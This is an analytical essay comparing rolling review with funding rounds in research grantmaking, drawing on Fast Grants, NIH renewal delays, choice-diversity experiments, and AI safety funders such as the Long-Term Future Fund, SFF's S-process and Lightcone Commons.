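Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research, shows how quickly a selective funder can decide. According to the organisers' account, a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the application form was designed to take less than 30 minutes. The programme awarded its first grants within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. The organisers say the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide.

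Over 2020 the programme received more than 6,000 applications and made a little over 260 grants, so it selected about 4% of applications rather than approving them first-come. At least three reviewers read each funded application, but they didn't need to agree, because the organisers wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. The 20 reviewers spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, or only four to eight minutes per application, so most rejections must have been very quick. The organisers doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, although they did not recommend 48-hour decisions for every kind of grant.

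In a survey of recipients, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. These answers probably overstate the benefit, because the funder was asking its own grantees, who had reason to be grateful and could only guess what would have happened otherwise. The organisers thought most recipients might eventually have found the money elsewhere, and estimated that some important work had happened perhaps six months sooner. The survey also doesn't distinguish the value of a fast decision from the value of the money.

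Studies of late NIH renewals come closer to isolating the effect of delay, because every project in them eventually got its money. The NIH's main research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which a lab can apply to renew it. About a fifth of renewed grants had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compared labs that had these gaps with labs whose renewals arrived on time.

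For labs with only one R01, spending fell by 52% over 16 months, starting three months before the old grant ended. In the worst month, it was 96% lower than in labs without a funding gap. Labs with several R01s kept their spending stable. Tham found no clear effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Labs may have used the time to write, and a delay of a few months may be hard to see in annual publication counts.

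In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 labs with a single R01 grant. People whose lab had a funding gap of more than 30 days were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. The effect lasted at least five years, and about half of the people affected seem to have left the country. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people in labs without a gap. Among 13,500 people in labs with several grants, they found no effect on jobs or earnings.

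The NIH did not assign the delays at random, and weaker renewal applications could take longer to approve. But the main results held up when the researchers accounted for how many times each lab had resubmitted, and the two groups of labs looked similar beforehand. The delays also had no effect in labs with several grants, which is further evidence that lost funding caused the harm.

Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of 30 to 90 days. This looks more like a threshold than a steady loss of 2% a month, with staff leaving once the lab can't pay them and not returning when a later grant arrives. For an AI safety organisation that depends on one funder, cutting the wait from five months to three may make little difference if its money runs out after two. The funder would do more good by deciding on renewals several months before the old grant ends. New projects have no staff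 to lose yet, though their founders may not stay available.

Tham also concludes that when an agency holds back renewals in case better projects turn up later in the year, the harm from disrupting a lab could exceed the gain from choosing better, especially if the agency can't measure quality well.

### Short timelines and changing priorities

Many people in AI safety think they have only a few years to influence how advanced AI turns out. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson argues that funding has to move quickly because safety work has to keep up with AI progress, and that a few months can matter a great deal. The head of the Long-Term Future Fund made a similar case in *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025), citing a growing sense that the critical window might be near.

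Suppose a project produces value evenly from the day it starts until a date after which safety work no longer helps. If that date is ten years away, the project loses 0.8% of its value for each month of delay. The monthly loss is 1.7% if the date is five years away and 4.2% if it is two years away. The 2% used above corresponds to about four years. Projects that take longer to produce anything useful lose more. If a project needs a year to do so and the date is two years away, it loses 8.3% of its value for each month of delay. SFF's average wait of 11 months would use up almost half of a two-year window.

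Richardson's example is Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. According to *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus received its first $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in August 2023 and announced its launch that October. SFF gave it $455,000 later that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. The first grant brought Timaeus's work forward by a few months at most if SFF would have funded it anyway, but achieved much more if the early work persuaded SFF. Both accounts come from Manifund, which chose one of its successes, so they are weak evidence of how often quick small grants succeed.

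Fast progress can also be a reason to hold money back, because a new model or law may create more urgent work later in the year. Suppose a funder can pay for a project worth 10 points now. If it waits six months, there is a 40% chance that a project worth 20 will appear at the same price, and otherwise it can fund another project worth 10. Waiting yields 14 points on average, or 12.4 if the later project loses 2% of its value for each month of delay. Funding the first project immediately is better only if the loss exceeds about 5.5% a month.

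This argument supports keeping a reserve but not deciding slowly, since a funder using rolling review can hold money back and still answer applicants within a week. A long round may make it harder to respond to change, because reviewers judge plans that applicants wrote months ago. The SFF critique makes this complaint about the five-month wait. SFF's staff replied that advance grants exist to get money out faster, and that their grantmakers had approved more than $8 million of them in April and May 2026.

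A reserve is worth less if a lot of new money is about to reach the field. Short timelines also reduce its value, because they leave fewer future applicants worth saving for. If the funder in the twenty-applicant example expected only ten applicants in the time that mattered, its moving bar should start at 0.50 instead of 0.72.

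## How each procedure affects the mix of funded work

A project's value often depends on which others the funder supports, but the calculations so far add up project scores as though it didn't. If two teams propose nearly the same experiment, funding both adds little over funding one. A funder may also want variety for other reasons, which differ for research approaches, institutions and people.

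Diversity of research approach probably matters most to an AI safety funder. Nobody knows which approaches will work, and five projects built on the same idea could all fail for the same reason. But spreading money thinly across many approaches is a mistake if one is clearly more promising than the rest, or needs several teams to make progress.

Funding a range of institutions protects a funder if one closes or loses its independence, and it gives new groups a chance to build a track record. This range matters less to a funder that wants a question answered and doesn't mind by whom.

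A funder that seeks a diverse group of applicants, for example in gender, nationality or training, may find capable researchers whom its usual contacts would miss. Some funders also value fair access for its own sake. But diversity among applicants doesn't guarantee a variety of approaches, because applicants from ten countries may all have read the same papers and want to run the same experiment.

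### When the highest scorers make the worst set

Suppose a funder can make three equal grants and has five applicants. Three applicants work in area A and score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. One in area B scores 0.70, and one in area C scores 0.60. Projects in the same area overlap, so the best funded project in each area adds its full score, the second-best adds half its score and the third-best adds a quarter.

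If the funder judges each project alone against a bar of 0.75, it funds the three A projects. Together they are worth 0.90 + 0.85/2 + 0.80/4 = 1.525. The best set consists of the strongest project from each area and is worth 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.20.

The three A projects are the worst of the ten possible sets. A funder that approved the first three applicants would get 1.96 on average if applications arrived in random order. A funder that holds a round will still choose the A projects if it ranks all five projects by score and funds the top three.

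A funder that decides on one application at a time can do much better by judging each project on how much it would add to those already funded. Suppose the funder approves any project that would add at least 0.55. It funds the first A project to arrive. No other A project can then add more than 0.50, so the funder rejects the rest and funds B and C when they arrive. The total is 2.20 if the best A project arrived first and 2.10 if the weakest did, with an average of 2.15. This average recovers more than nine-tenths of the difference between 1.525 and 2.20.

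An unlucky order reduces the total more if the bar is too low or too high. With a bar of 0.40, the funder would approve the 0.80 project and then the 0.85 one, which adds 0.45. It would reject the 0.90 project, which by then adds only 0.275. If C applied before B, C would get the last grant, for a total of 1.85. A bar of 0.75 would be worse, because the funder would reject both B and C and finish the year with one A project and two unspent grants. To set the bar well, the funder needs some idea of which areas its later applicants will come from.

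The best set also depends on how much the projects overlap. If a second A project kept 80% of its score, the funder should choose the two best A projects and B, for a total of 2.28. Taking one project from each area is best only if the second A project keeps less than about 71% of its score. Some projects, such as an experiment and an independent attempt to repeat it, are worth more together than separately.

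### Choosing one project or several

Reviewers may overlook the mix of funded work when they make only one choice. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020), in *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, tested this effect in six experiments with 3,509 online participants. In one, participants imagined hiring for a technology company with five vacancies. Some filled one vacancy and others filled all five. Each vacancy had three candidates, at most one of whom was a woman.

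| Task | Women chosen by people making one choice | Women chosen by people choosing a group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring for a technology company | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Picking authors for a school English course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Hiring, then rating how much diversity mattered | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Hiring, with no mention of diversity | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Hiring, after reading that the company values diversity | 36.5% | 37.1% |
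| Hiring a leader for a real business-pitch team | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Recommending speakers for a real conference | 32.2% | 45.8% |

The differences for the school course and for the hiring task with a rating were close to the threshold of statistical significance. The other differences were clear, except that the two groups chose almost the same share of women when participants had read that the company values diversity. In the pitch competition, participants earned a $1 bonus if their team won, which gave them some reason to choose well. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders so that most were women, people making a single choice picked fewer men, so the effect seems to be more about variety than about attitudes to women.

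Adding one sentence about the company's values removed the gap, which suggests that people choosing one at a time had been thinking less about diversity. They also reported this when asked.

All participants, including those who made only one choice, compared candidates side by side. Comparing applicants for a single grant may therefore do little to diversify the funded work if no reviewer is responsible for the whole set. The experiments most resemble a fund whose managers each handle their own applications without seeing the others' grants. They are less like one grantmaker who decides on twenty applications over a year and can remember the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues say that choices actually spread over time still need testing. A candidate's gender is also much easier to see than a proposal's overlap with another, so the effect may differ in size for research approaches.

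People who choose several things at once can also choose too much variety. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) offered students a free snack at each of three weekly classes. Of those who chose all three snacks in advance, 45% picked three different kinds, compared with 8% of those who chose one each week. Read and Loewenstein later asked 84 students who had chosen in advance whether they would still want the same snacks. Of the 37 who wanted a change, 31 wanted less variety.

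Read and Loewenstein also ran a test on Halloween. All 13 children who took two chocolate bars at one house took two different kinds. Of the 25 who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, less than a minute apart, only 12 did. In a follow-up, *Which Is Better* (2001), participants who chose two audio tracks at once were more likely to pick a varied pair than those who chose one at a time, but participants liked the less varied pairs most.

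Variety is probably worth more to a research funder than to these students. Read and Loewenstein explain the students' choices partly by saying that people overestimate how long they will stay tired of a snack. Their appetite for it recovers within a week, but two grants for the same experiment still overlap a year later. Read and Loewenstein also say that choosing things together is usually better when one can replace or complement another.

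But a panel could still spread its grants across areas out of habit. If the C project scored 0.30 instead of 0.60, taking one project from each area would yield 1.90, while taking the two best A projects and B would yield 2.025. Panels may also aim for a mix that looks respectable. In *Diversity Thresholds*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2018) found that unusually many large American companies had exactly two women on their boards, and argued that groups under scrutiny try to match their peers.

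Some of Read and Loewenstein's students who chose weekly could see their earlier choices on the form, but they picked hardly more variety than the other students who chose weekly. Showing reviewers a list of past grants may therefore not be enough under rolling review. The funder should also tell them that overlap lowers a project's value, and by roughly how much.

### Who gets to the front of the queue

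Under first-come approval, the mix also depends on who can apply quickly. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) opened a fast-track call for coronavirus research in April 2020, with €1.5 million for about 30 projects. It planned to accept applications until September but closed the call in less than a week, according to Vox Magazine's *Scientists complain about corona research application* (2020). Belle Derks, who chaired an academy of younger scientists, had been caring for family while trying to write an application on who gets to prioritise work during the pandemic.

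Other Dutch funders have judged applications on merit but considered only the earliest ones. The Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) admitted the first 215 eligible applications for its 2026–27 fellowships and encouraged people to apply early. RVO's *Open Competition Domain Science* (2025) describes a €50 million NWO competition that would close early if 420 applications arrived. Stimuleringsfonds, a design and culture fund, also took a limited number of applications per round, in order of submission (*Changes grant schemes 2026*). Reviewers can still choose a varied set, but only from the people who applied before the limit was reached.

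First-come approval favors applicants who hear about a call early or have a well-staffed grants office. LSE's *Short notice research funding calls are bad for researchers and research* (2021) notes that some researchers have had advance notice that others did not, and that even the suspicion that a call favors insiders can discourage people from applying.

These examples don't show which kinds of applicant got the places. The closest evidence is from the NSF, where engineering and biology proposals came from fewer institutions after deadlines ended, while applicant demographics barely changed. But those programmes had no race for places, so they are weak evidence of what a race would do.

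A funding round that opens only briefly can shut people out in much the same way. Innovate UK, a British public funder, opened a £10 million call for offshore wind technology on 29 May 2026 and closed it on 3 June, leaving applicants three working days. It had announced the call in April but released the full details only the day before it opened. In Times Higher Education's *UKRI's three-day research grant call 'unfair on applicants'* (2026), a university research director argues that such short calls keep out the best teams and put heavy pressure on research offices. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Innovate UK's parent body, normally expects calls to stay open for at least eight weeks. Its councils sometimes rush because they lose any money they don't spend within the financial year.

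An annual round can exclude people even when its deadline is announced months ahead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set a deadline of 22 April for its 2026 main round. Someone who left a job in May to start a safety project had missed it, although they could still ask for an advance grant. Individuals also had to find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money for them, before applying. That rule would hinder newcomers under any procedure, but a fixed deadline gives them less time to find a sponsor.

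Some funders limit applications from each institution, which stops large universities from filling the queue. UKRI's *Demand management for funding applications* describes both flat limits and limits set in proportion to data about each applicant or organisation. A flat limit does more to spread applications across institutions, but it leaves part of the selection to the universities. Bournemouth University's *NERC standard grants July 2019 deadline internal competition launched* (2019) announced an internal competition because the environmental research council would reject a university's excess applications, starting with the last to arrive. Bournemouth's researchers had to declare their interest by 29 March for a July deadline.

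A lottery can limit reviewers' workload without rewarding speed. Wellcome, a British medical charity, may cap the number of applications it reviews in new themed calls and choose at random which ones go forward, according to its *Rethinking the future of research funding*. Everyone still has until the deadline to apply, and the applications that reach reviewers have, on average, the same mix as those submitted. Like a first-come queue, the lottery may exclude excellent proposals.

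### Separate budgets

Under either procedure, a funder can protect an area of work by giving it a separate budget. Astralis Foundation offers around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. It assesses applications as they arrive and advises people to apply early. Proposals on other topics can't use up this money, though early proposals on the same topic can.

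Dividing the budget by date also protects later applicants. For a 2019 pilot scheme, NWO split €2.5 million equally among five sets of applications. With a limit of €50,000 per project, each set had enough money for at least ten grants.

Separate budgets lower the total value of the funded work. Suppose the twenty applicants in the earlier example divide evenly among five areas, and the funder reserves one grant for each area. A year-end round then picks the best of four applicants in each area, for a total of 4.00 instead of 4.29. The total under the best moving bar falls further, from 4.13 to 3.71, because a funder with only one grant per area can't make up for an early mistake. The funder should reserve grants by area only if it values the wider spread more than the value it loses.

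A funder holding a round can use a less rigid rule. Regieorgaan SIA, a Dutch funder of applied research, sets out one in its *Call for proposals EN CIIIC Learning Communities 2026* (2026). It selects the highest-priority application first, then the best from the remaining themes. Any money left goes to the next-best applications regardless of theme. In the example with areas A, B and C, this rule would pick the best set. A funder using rolling review could reserve money for each area until, say, October, then open whatever remains to all areas.

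### Reserved tracks and independent evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives certain values their own evaluators and budgets. Its Freedom Track is for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and its Fairness Track is for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that politics tends to associate each value with one side, so a panel seeking consensus may neglect both values. Each of these two tracks has three evaluators, while the Main Track has six. Applicants can flag their proposals for a track, but evaluators in every track may consider any eligible application.

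| Track | 2024 estimate | 2024 recommendations | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | $3–10 million | $11.8 million | $6–12 million | $15.0 million |
| Freedom | $1–3 million | $3.3 million | $2–4 million | $14.0 million |
| Fairness | $1–3 million | $2.3 million | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |

The Fairness Track changed which institutions got money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the track's evaluators recommended a total of $892,000 for university groups at Brown, Berkeley, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt. Evaluators in the other tracks recommended nothing for these groups.

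The Freedom Track worked less like a reserved budget in 2025. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that evaluators crossed track boundaries substantially. The Freedom evaluators recommended $14.0 million, but applications that targeted freedom, alone or with fairness, received $11.8 million in recommendations from all the evaluators combined. At least $2.2 million of the Freedom evaluators' recommendations was therefore for other work. SFF's 2026 theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are stricter because each has its own evaluators, who consider only applications to that theme.

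Independent evaluators can widen the mix even without themes, if the funder doesn't average their scores. Suppose three evaluators score one project 9, 3 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 6. The second has the higher average, but if each evaluator controls a third of the money, the one who gave the 9 can fund the first project. SFF's method of combining evaluations, the S-process, generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. Lightcone Commons uses the same method and lets donors choose whose evaluations to follow or bring their own evaluators (Mowshowitz, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

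Under rolling review, each evaluator could approve grants from a personal budget as applications arrive. But they would need to see one another's decisions, or three people could each fund the same kind of project. Adding evaluators will also do little to broaden the mix if they all rely on the same rules of thumb, such as trusting familiar organisations. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that SFF evaluators have too little time to investigate every promising application and inevitably rely on rules of thumb. SFF changes its evaluators between rounds, although the two publicly named members of its Freedom Track were the same in 2024 and 2025.

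## How AI safety philanthropies combine open applications with rounds

The Long-Term Future Fund is the closest thing AI safety has to a before-and-after test of rounds and open applications. It held three rounds a year until 2021, then decided on applications as they arrived, went back to rounds in 2025 and closed in August 2026. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. But its budget, staff and applicants changed along with its procedure, so its history is better evidence of why grantmakers switch than of which procedure picks better projects.

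### One fund, two changes

In 2019 and 2020, the fund received about 50 applications and gave away about $450,000 per round. A new chair, who started in February 2021, pushed for rolling review. Other funders either had deadlines or supported a narrower range of work, so a fund that took any application at any time could find projects that nobody else would have paid for. The chair later guessed that this had made the fund considerably more useful.

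The fund received about 18 applications a month in 2020. Bergal (2023) gives monthly averages of 35 for the second half of 2021, 69 for 2022 and 90 for early 2023. The first doubling coincided with the change of procedure, but the second happened while the procedure stayed the same. Open intake therefore can't explain all the growth, although news of it may have spread slowly.

The fund also approved a larger share of its applications. In 2020 it funded 34 of 211, or 16%, for about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878, or 30%, for about $9.1 million. Open intake may have attracted better projects, or the fund may have lowered its bar because it was spending seven times as much. These figures are consistent with either explanation.

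In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost one of its largest sources of money. More people applied to the fund, and each decision became harder because less money was available. The managers raised their bar. Bergal calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, assuming their scores had kept the same meaning. Those grantees therefore benefited from applying before the collapse. Rounds would have done little to prevent this, since two of the year's three would probably have been over by November.

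In 2023, the fund had many applications that would have passed the old bar but not the new one. Managers held some of them while waiting for more donations, and tried to interest other grantmakers in them. Holding an application is better for the funder than rejecting it, because the project stays available if money arrives. But applicants are left waiting for an answer, and may turn down other work for a grant they never receive.

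Rolling review also changed how the managers worked together. They had discussed grants a great deal when they held rounds, but by 2023 they handled most applications individually, with the chair giving a second opinion. The chair saw no particular reason to think that the quality of grants had declined, and considered slow and unreliable replies the main failure. This is somewhat reassuring, but managers who rarely discuss one another's applications would also have trouble noticing a decline.

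The Long-Term Future Fund described its return to rounds as a trial. Besides resetting the bar, the managers hoped to give donors clearer feedback on what their money achieved and applicants a date they could rely on. They thought the field now had many more promising projects but less easily accessible money. They planned to answer everyone already in the queue by 1 February and to fund the highest-priority projects quickly, but they expected to defer most of the other promising ones to the round, which would not finish until the end of March.

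The reasons the fund's head gave for the 2026 closure had little to do with either rolling review or rounds. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, other grantmakers now ran large programmes for small grants, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies or groups working close to politics, also created legal or reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. The closure is therefore no evidence against rounds. The growth after 2021 is likewise only weak evidence for rolling review.

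### Value curves and turns

The managers planned to spend most of the remaining balance through a round that used SFF's S-process, which lets several evaluators share a budget without having to agree.

Each evaluator first draws a curve for each project showing the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. The curve usually falls as funding rises, because a project's first $50,000 might pay for its founder and the next $50,000 for something less essential. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, an algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time adding money to the project where that evaluator values the next dollar most.

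Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each, and the algorithm allocates the money in steps of $50,000. The table shows the value per dollar that each evaluator assigns to a project's first and second $50,000.

| Project | First evaluator: first $50,000 | First evaluator: second $50,000 | Second evaluator: first $50,000 | Second evaluator: second $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
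| B | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

The first evaluator gives $50,000 to A, and the second gives $50,000 to C. On the next turn, the first evaluator values another $50,000 for A at 6 and a first $50,000 for B at 8, so it funds B. The second evaluator still prefers C and funds it again. The final grants are $50,000 each for A and B and $100,000 for C, although the first evaluator thinks C is nearly worthless. If the algorithm had averaged the two sets of curves and funded the highest averages first, A would have received $100,000 and C only $50,000.

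The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator can allocate. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also created a simulated evaluator from the average of everyone's curves. SFF reports that it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in recommendations, or only about 10%.

### Splitting the bill

When several funders take part, they also have to decide who pays for the projects they all like. They can negotiate this case by case. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes sharing the cost of a postdoctoral position with another fund because some of the research suited that fund better. But negotiating separately over hundreds of projects would take far too long.

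In Lightcone Commons, funders split the cost of a shared project in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $1 million and another $3 million. The first wants a project to have up to $100,000, and the second up to $150,000. For the first $100,000, the first funder pays $25,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

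Funders have a reason to hold rounds even if they have no trouble judging applicants one at a time. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that charitable donors prefer to go last, because they can save their money if somebody else has already paid. If funders decide at different times, each has a reason to wait for the others, which may delay funding for a good project. A round removes this reason to wait by having funders commit at the same time.

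The rule still depends on funders being honest. If the first funder in the example pretended not to care about the project, the second would pay the full $150,000, and the first would save $25,000. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants in four SFF rounds, accepts that people can game the S-process to some extent but thinks gaming it would be obvious to the others. That seems plausible among a dozen people who talk to one another, but less certain on a platform open to any trusted donor who gives away $100,000 a year.

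A round also lets a funder see how far its money falls short. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that used the S-process, received about 600 requests totalling about $150 million in one round. One evaluator found $15–20 million of grants that would have met the usual bar, but expected the programme to distribute only $5–10 million. A funder approving projects one at a time at that bar would have run out of money with a third or more of the qualifying projects still to come.

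### Money before the round

Advance grants are meant to avoid the wait for funding, which is the main problem with rounds. A funder gives each selected grantmaker a budget, which they can use to pay projects immediately without anyone else's approval. If a project also receives funding in the next round, the first part of that award goes back into the grantmaker's budget.

Suppose a grantmaker pays a project $10,000 in June, and the round makes its decisions in October.

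| Round's award | Returned to the grantmaker's budget | New money for the project | Project's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

If the round awards the project nothing, the project keeps its $10,000, and the grantmaker has $10,000 less to give away next time. The money came from the funder, so the grantmaker loses influence but no personal wealth. Other projects also lose, since the grantmaker might have funded them instead. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka encourages funders to refund part of an advance if the project narrowly missed an award, and to give bigger budgets to grantmakers whose choices turn out well.

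A grantmaker whose advances are usually repaid can fund much more with the same budget. If half of the money comes back after every round, $100,000 eventually pays for $200,000 of advances. If 80% comes back, it pays for $500,000. The grantmaker is in effect running a rolling review and sets the bar by what the next round will probably fund. This makes the bar easier to guess, but it rewards grantmakers for predicting the evaluators' choices rather than making better ones, because a grantmaker who backs an excellent project that the evaluators overlook loses the money.

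The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results give some idea of how often an advance exceeds the round's eventual recommendation. The fund lists 88 recommendations, and 82 of the projects had already been promised or paid an advance, for a total of $7.67 million. For 75 of the 82, the recommendation was at least as large as the advance. The other seven advances exceeded their recommendations by a total of $0.59 million. The largest gap was for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had an advance of $235,000 and a recommendation of $85,000. The Center for AI Safety had an advance of $433,911 and a recommendation of $289,000.

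On these figures, the round failed to cover about 8% of the money advanced. The real share is probably higher, because the list leaves out projects that the round rejected entirely. Evaluators had about 120 proposals that year, so around 30 are missing from the list. Most proposals needed an approved advance to be sure of a place in the round, and any money advanced to the rejected ones was a complete loss to the grantmakers' budgets.

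Advances also left applicants waiting for most of the money. Of the $34.92 million that SFF expected to distribute in connection with the round, it had paid out $6.74 million, or 19%, as advances. The median advance on the list was $40,000, and some were tiny compared with the later recommendation. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, for example, received a $20,000 advance before a recommendation for $783,000. A small payment can keep a one-person project going until the autumn, but an organisation with ten staff can't do much with $20,000.

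Grantmakers have since used advances more heavily. They approved at least $8 million in April and May 2026, more than the combined total for all projects on the 2025 list. The 2026 round also had many more proposals, so the typical project did not necessarily get more.

### Two hundred proposals at once

Zach Stein-Perlman, an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, published a long list of complaints in *SFF is very suboptimal*. One was that the annual round was slow, but most concerned the evaluators' work. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. For one task, they had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score each for interest, about 20 seconds each. The forms were so long that Stein-Perlman read none in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

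Stein-Perlman also thought evaluators often misunderstood their value curves. One experienced evaluator had drawn curves implying that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. A participant who suspected these curves were their own replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the criticisms. Such mistakes matter because the algorithm follows the curves exactly. In the earlier example, if the second evaluator had carelessly entered 0 for C's second $50,000, that money would have gone to A.

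Other complaints were that the software did not draw evaluators' attention to how long an applicant could survive on its existing money, or to whether another funder would pay if SFF didn't. Nobody was responsible for following an organisation from one year to the next, and most evaluators were new to the job and had little training.

Matching pledges caused particular confusion. A matching pledge pays out only if the organisation raises money elsewhere, and in 2025 the algorithm boosted applicants who accepted one. FAR AI, a research organisation, received a pledge of up to $719,000 that paid 25 cents for every outside dollar, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million to claim the full amount. In 2026, evaluators heard the details of how these pledges worked only at the very end, and Stein-Perlman doubted that the resulting recommendations would reflect the evaluators' views.

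The organisers disputed some of this. They said evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but needed to form opinions on only 50 and had tools for dividing up the work. The bug that made the skimming task impossible to complete affected three proposals, and the organisers fixed it within a day of hearing about it. They also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would bring in more low-effort applications that would compete with serious ones for attention.

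The corrections are fair, but they don't solve the main problem, which is how little time evaluators have for each proposal. Thirty hours allows 15 minutes each for 120 proposals, or nine minutes each for 200. An evaluator who skims everything in an hour and spends the rest of the time on 50 proposals can give each of them 35 minutes, with no time left for meetings. Mowshowitz found Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid and felt very short of time despite sometimes working several times the suggested hours. Mowshowitz also thought it was impossible to keep track of that many applications at once.

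This weakens the usual argument for a big annual round. With more proposals, the best five or fifty are better, but the funder can find them only if someone can still compare them all. When a round gets too large, evaluators fall back on summaries and first impressions. Stein-Perlman, an evaluator, guessed before the funders had made their 2026 decisions that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Both Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz still liked the idea behind the S-process.

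### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Commons keeps the S-process but drops much of the procedure around it. An application no longer needs an advance grant to compete on equal terms. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. The platform has no special tracks and doesn't treat matching pledges differently.

Evaluators also keep a ranked list of projects and update it each quarterly round, so a project that narrowly misses in October can still be near the top in January. That could recover most of the quality a funder loses by dividing the year into quarters. In the twenty-applicant example, four separate quarterly rounds produced 4.00. Suppose instead that unsuccessful projects stay in contention and the funder makes one grant in each of the first three quarters and two in the last.

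The first pick is the best of five projects and averages 0.83. The second is the best of the four left over and five new ones, and averages 0.86. The third averages 0.88, and the last two, chosen from 17 projects, add 1.68. The total is 4.25, close to the single annual round's 4.29 and better than the 4.13 from the best moving bar. The calculation assumes that every unsuccessful applicant is still available in December, though the strongest may not be.

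Ranking projects also helps when nobody knows the budget. Shortly before the first round, Habryka listed $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that other funders contributed another $10 million. About $5 million of that would come from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and the other contributors had tentatively offered a little over $9 million. Any of them could still withdraw. A funder using rolling review would have struggled to decide how good a project had to be to get funding. The evaluators on Lightcone Commons could rank far more projects than they expected to fund, and the algorithm would work down their lists until the money ran out. Funders must pay within two months of all approving the final allocation, or lose their place on the platform.

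The new arrangement takes more of evaluators' time over a year. Habryka estimates at least 40–50 hours to get started and another 20–30 for each round, or 120–170 hours for someone who joins for four rounds. In return, evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, or $20,000 on $1 million. The pay should make it easier to recruit good people. It also gives evaluators a financial reason to recommend what donors already like, though donors can read their arguments and compare them with others'.

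Habryka also disagrees with SFF's organisers about long forms. The application has four required sections, and according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, applicants can keep editing it after they submit, so evaluators are less likely to judge an out-of-date plan. This format also makes applying very easy, so staff read everything first and give each application several ratings from one to five stars. They add subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. These ratings could become the real selection, because an application with a poor rating may never get a second reader if evaluators no longer have to look at every one. One commenter asked how much the staff's own criteria would influence where the money went.

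The platform can still serve donors who care about one subject. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications made through a separate page sponsored by Ought also enter the standard round.

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. Before the round, Habryka had expected funders to give $15–25 million. A first round can show whether the software works and the money arrives on time, but judging the quality of the grants will take much longer. Outsiders may find these grants harder to judge than SFF's, because SFF has published its recommendations for years, while Lightcone Commons lets each funder and evaluator decide whether to publish theirs.

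Direct grants, the platform's version of advances, were limited in the first round. Habryka wants most successful applicants in later rounds to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. If that happens, the quarterly round will mainly settle final amounts and share costs among funders, while individual grantmakers decide which projects can start.

### Deciding without a common round

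Several other AI safety funders decide on applications as they arrive but get some of the benefits of a round in other ways.

| Programme | Money | Size of grants | When it decides | Help for urgent projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFF, 2025 | $34.3 million recommended | About $16,000 to $2 million | One main round a year | Advance grants |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | $15–25 million expected | Up to the funders | Rounds every three months | Direct grants |
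| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start | Mostly under $150,000 | As applications arrive | Rolling decisions |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About $40 million, could grow | Mostly $50,000 to $5 million | As applications arrived, until a closing date | Faster decisions on some research expenses |
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | $1 million | $5,000 to $50,000 | As reviews finished, within a month | Priority review for early applicants |

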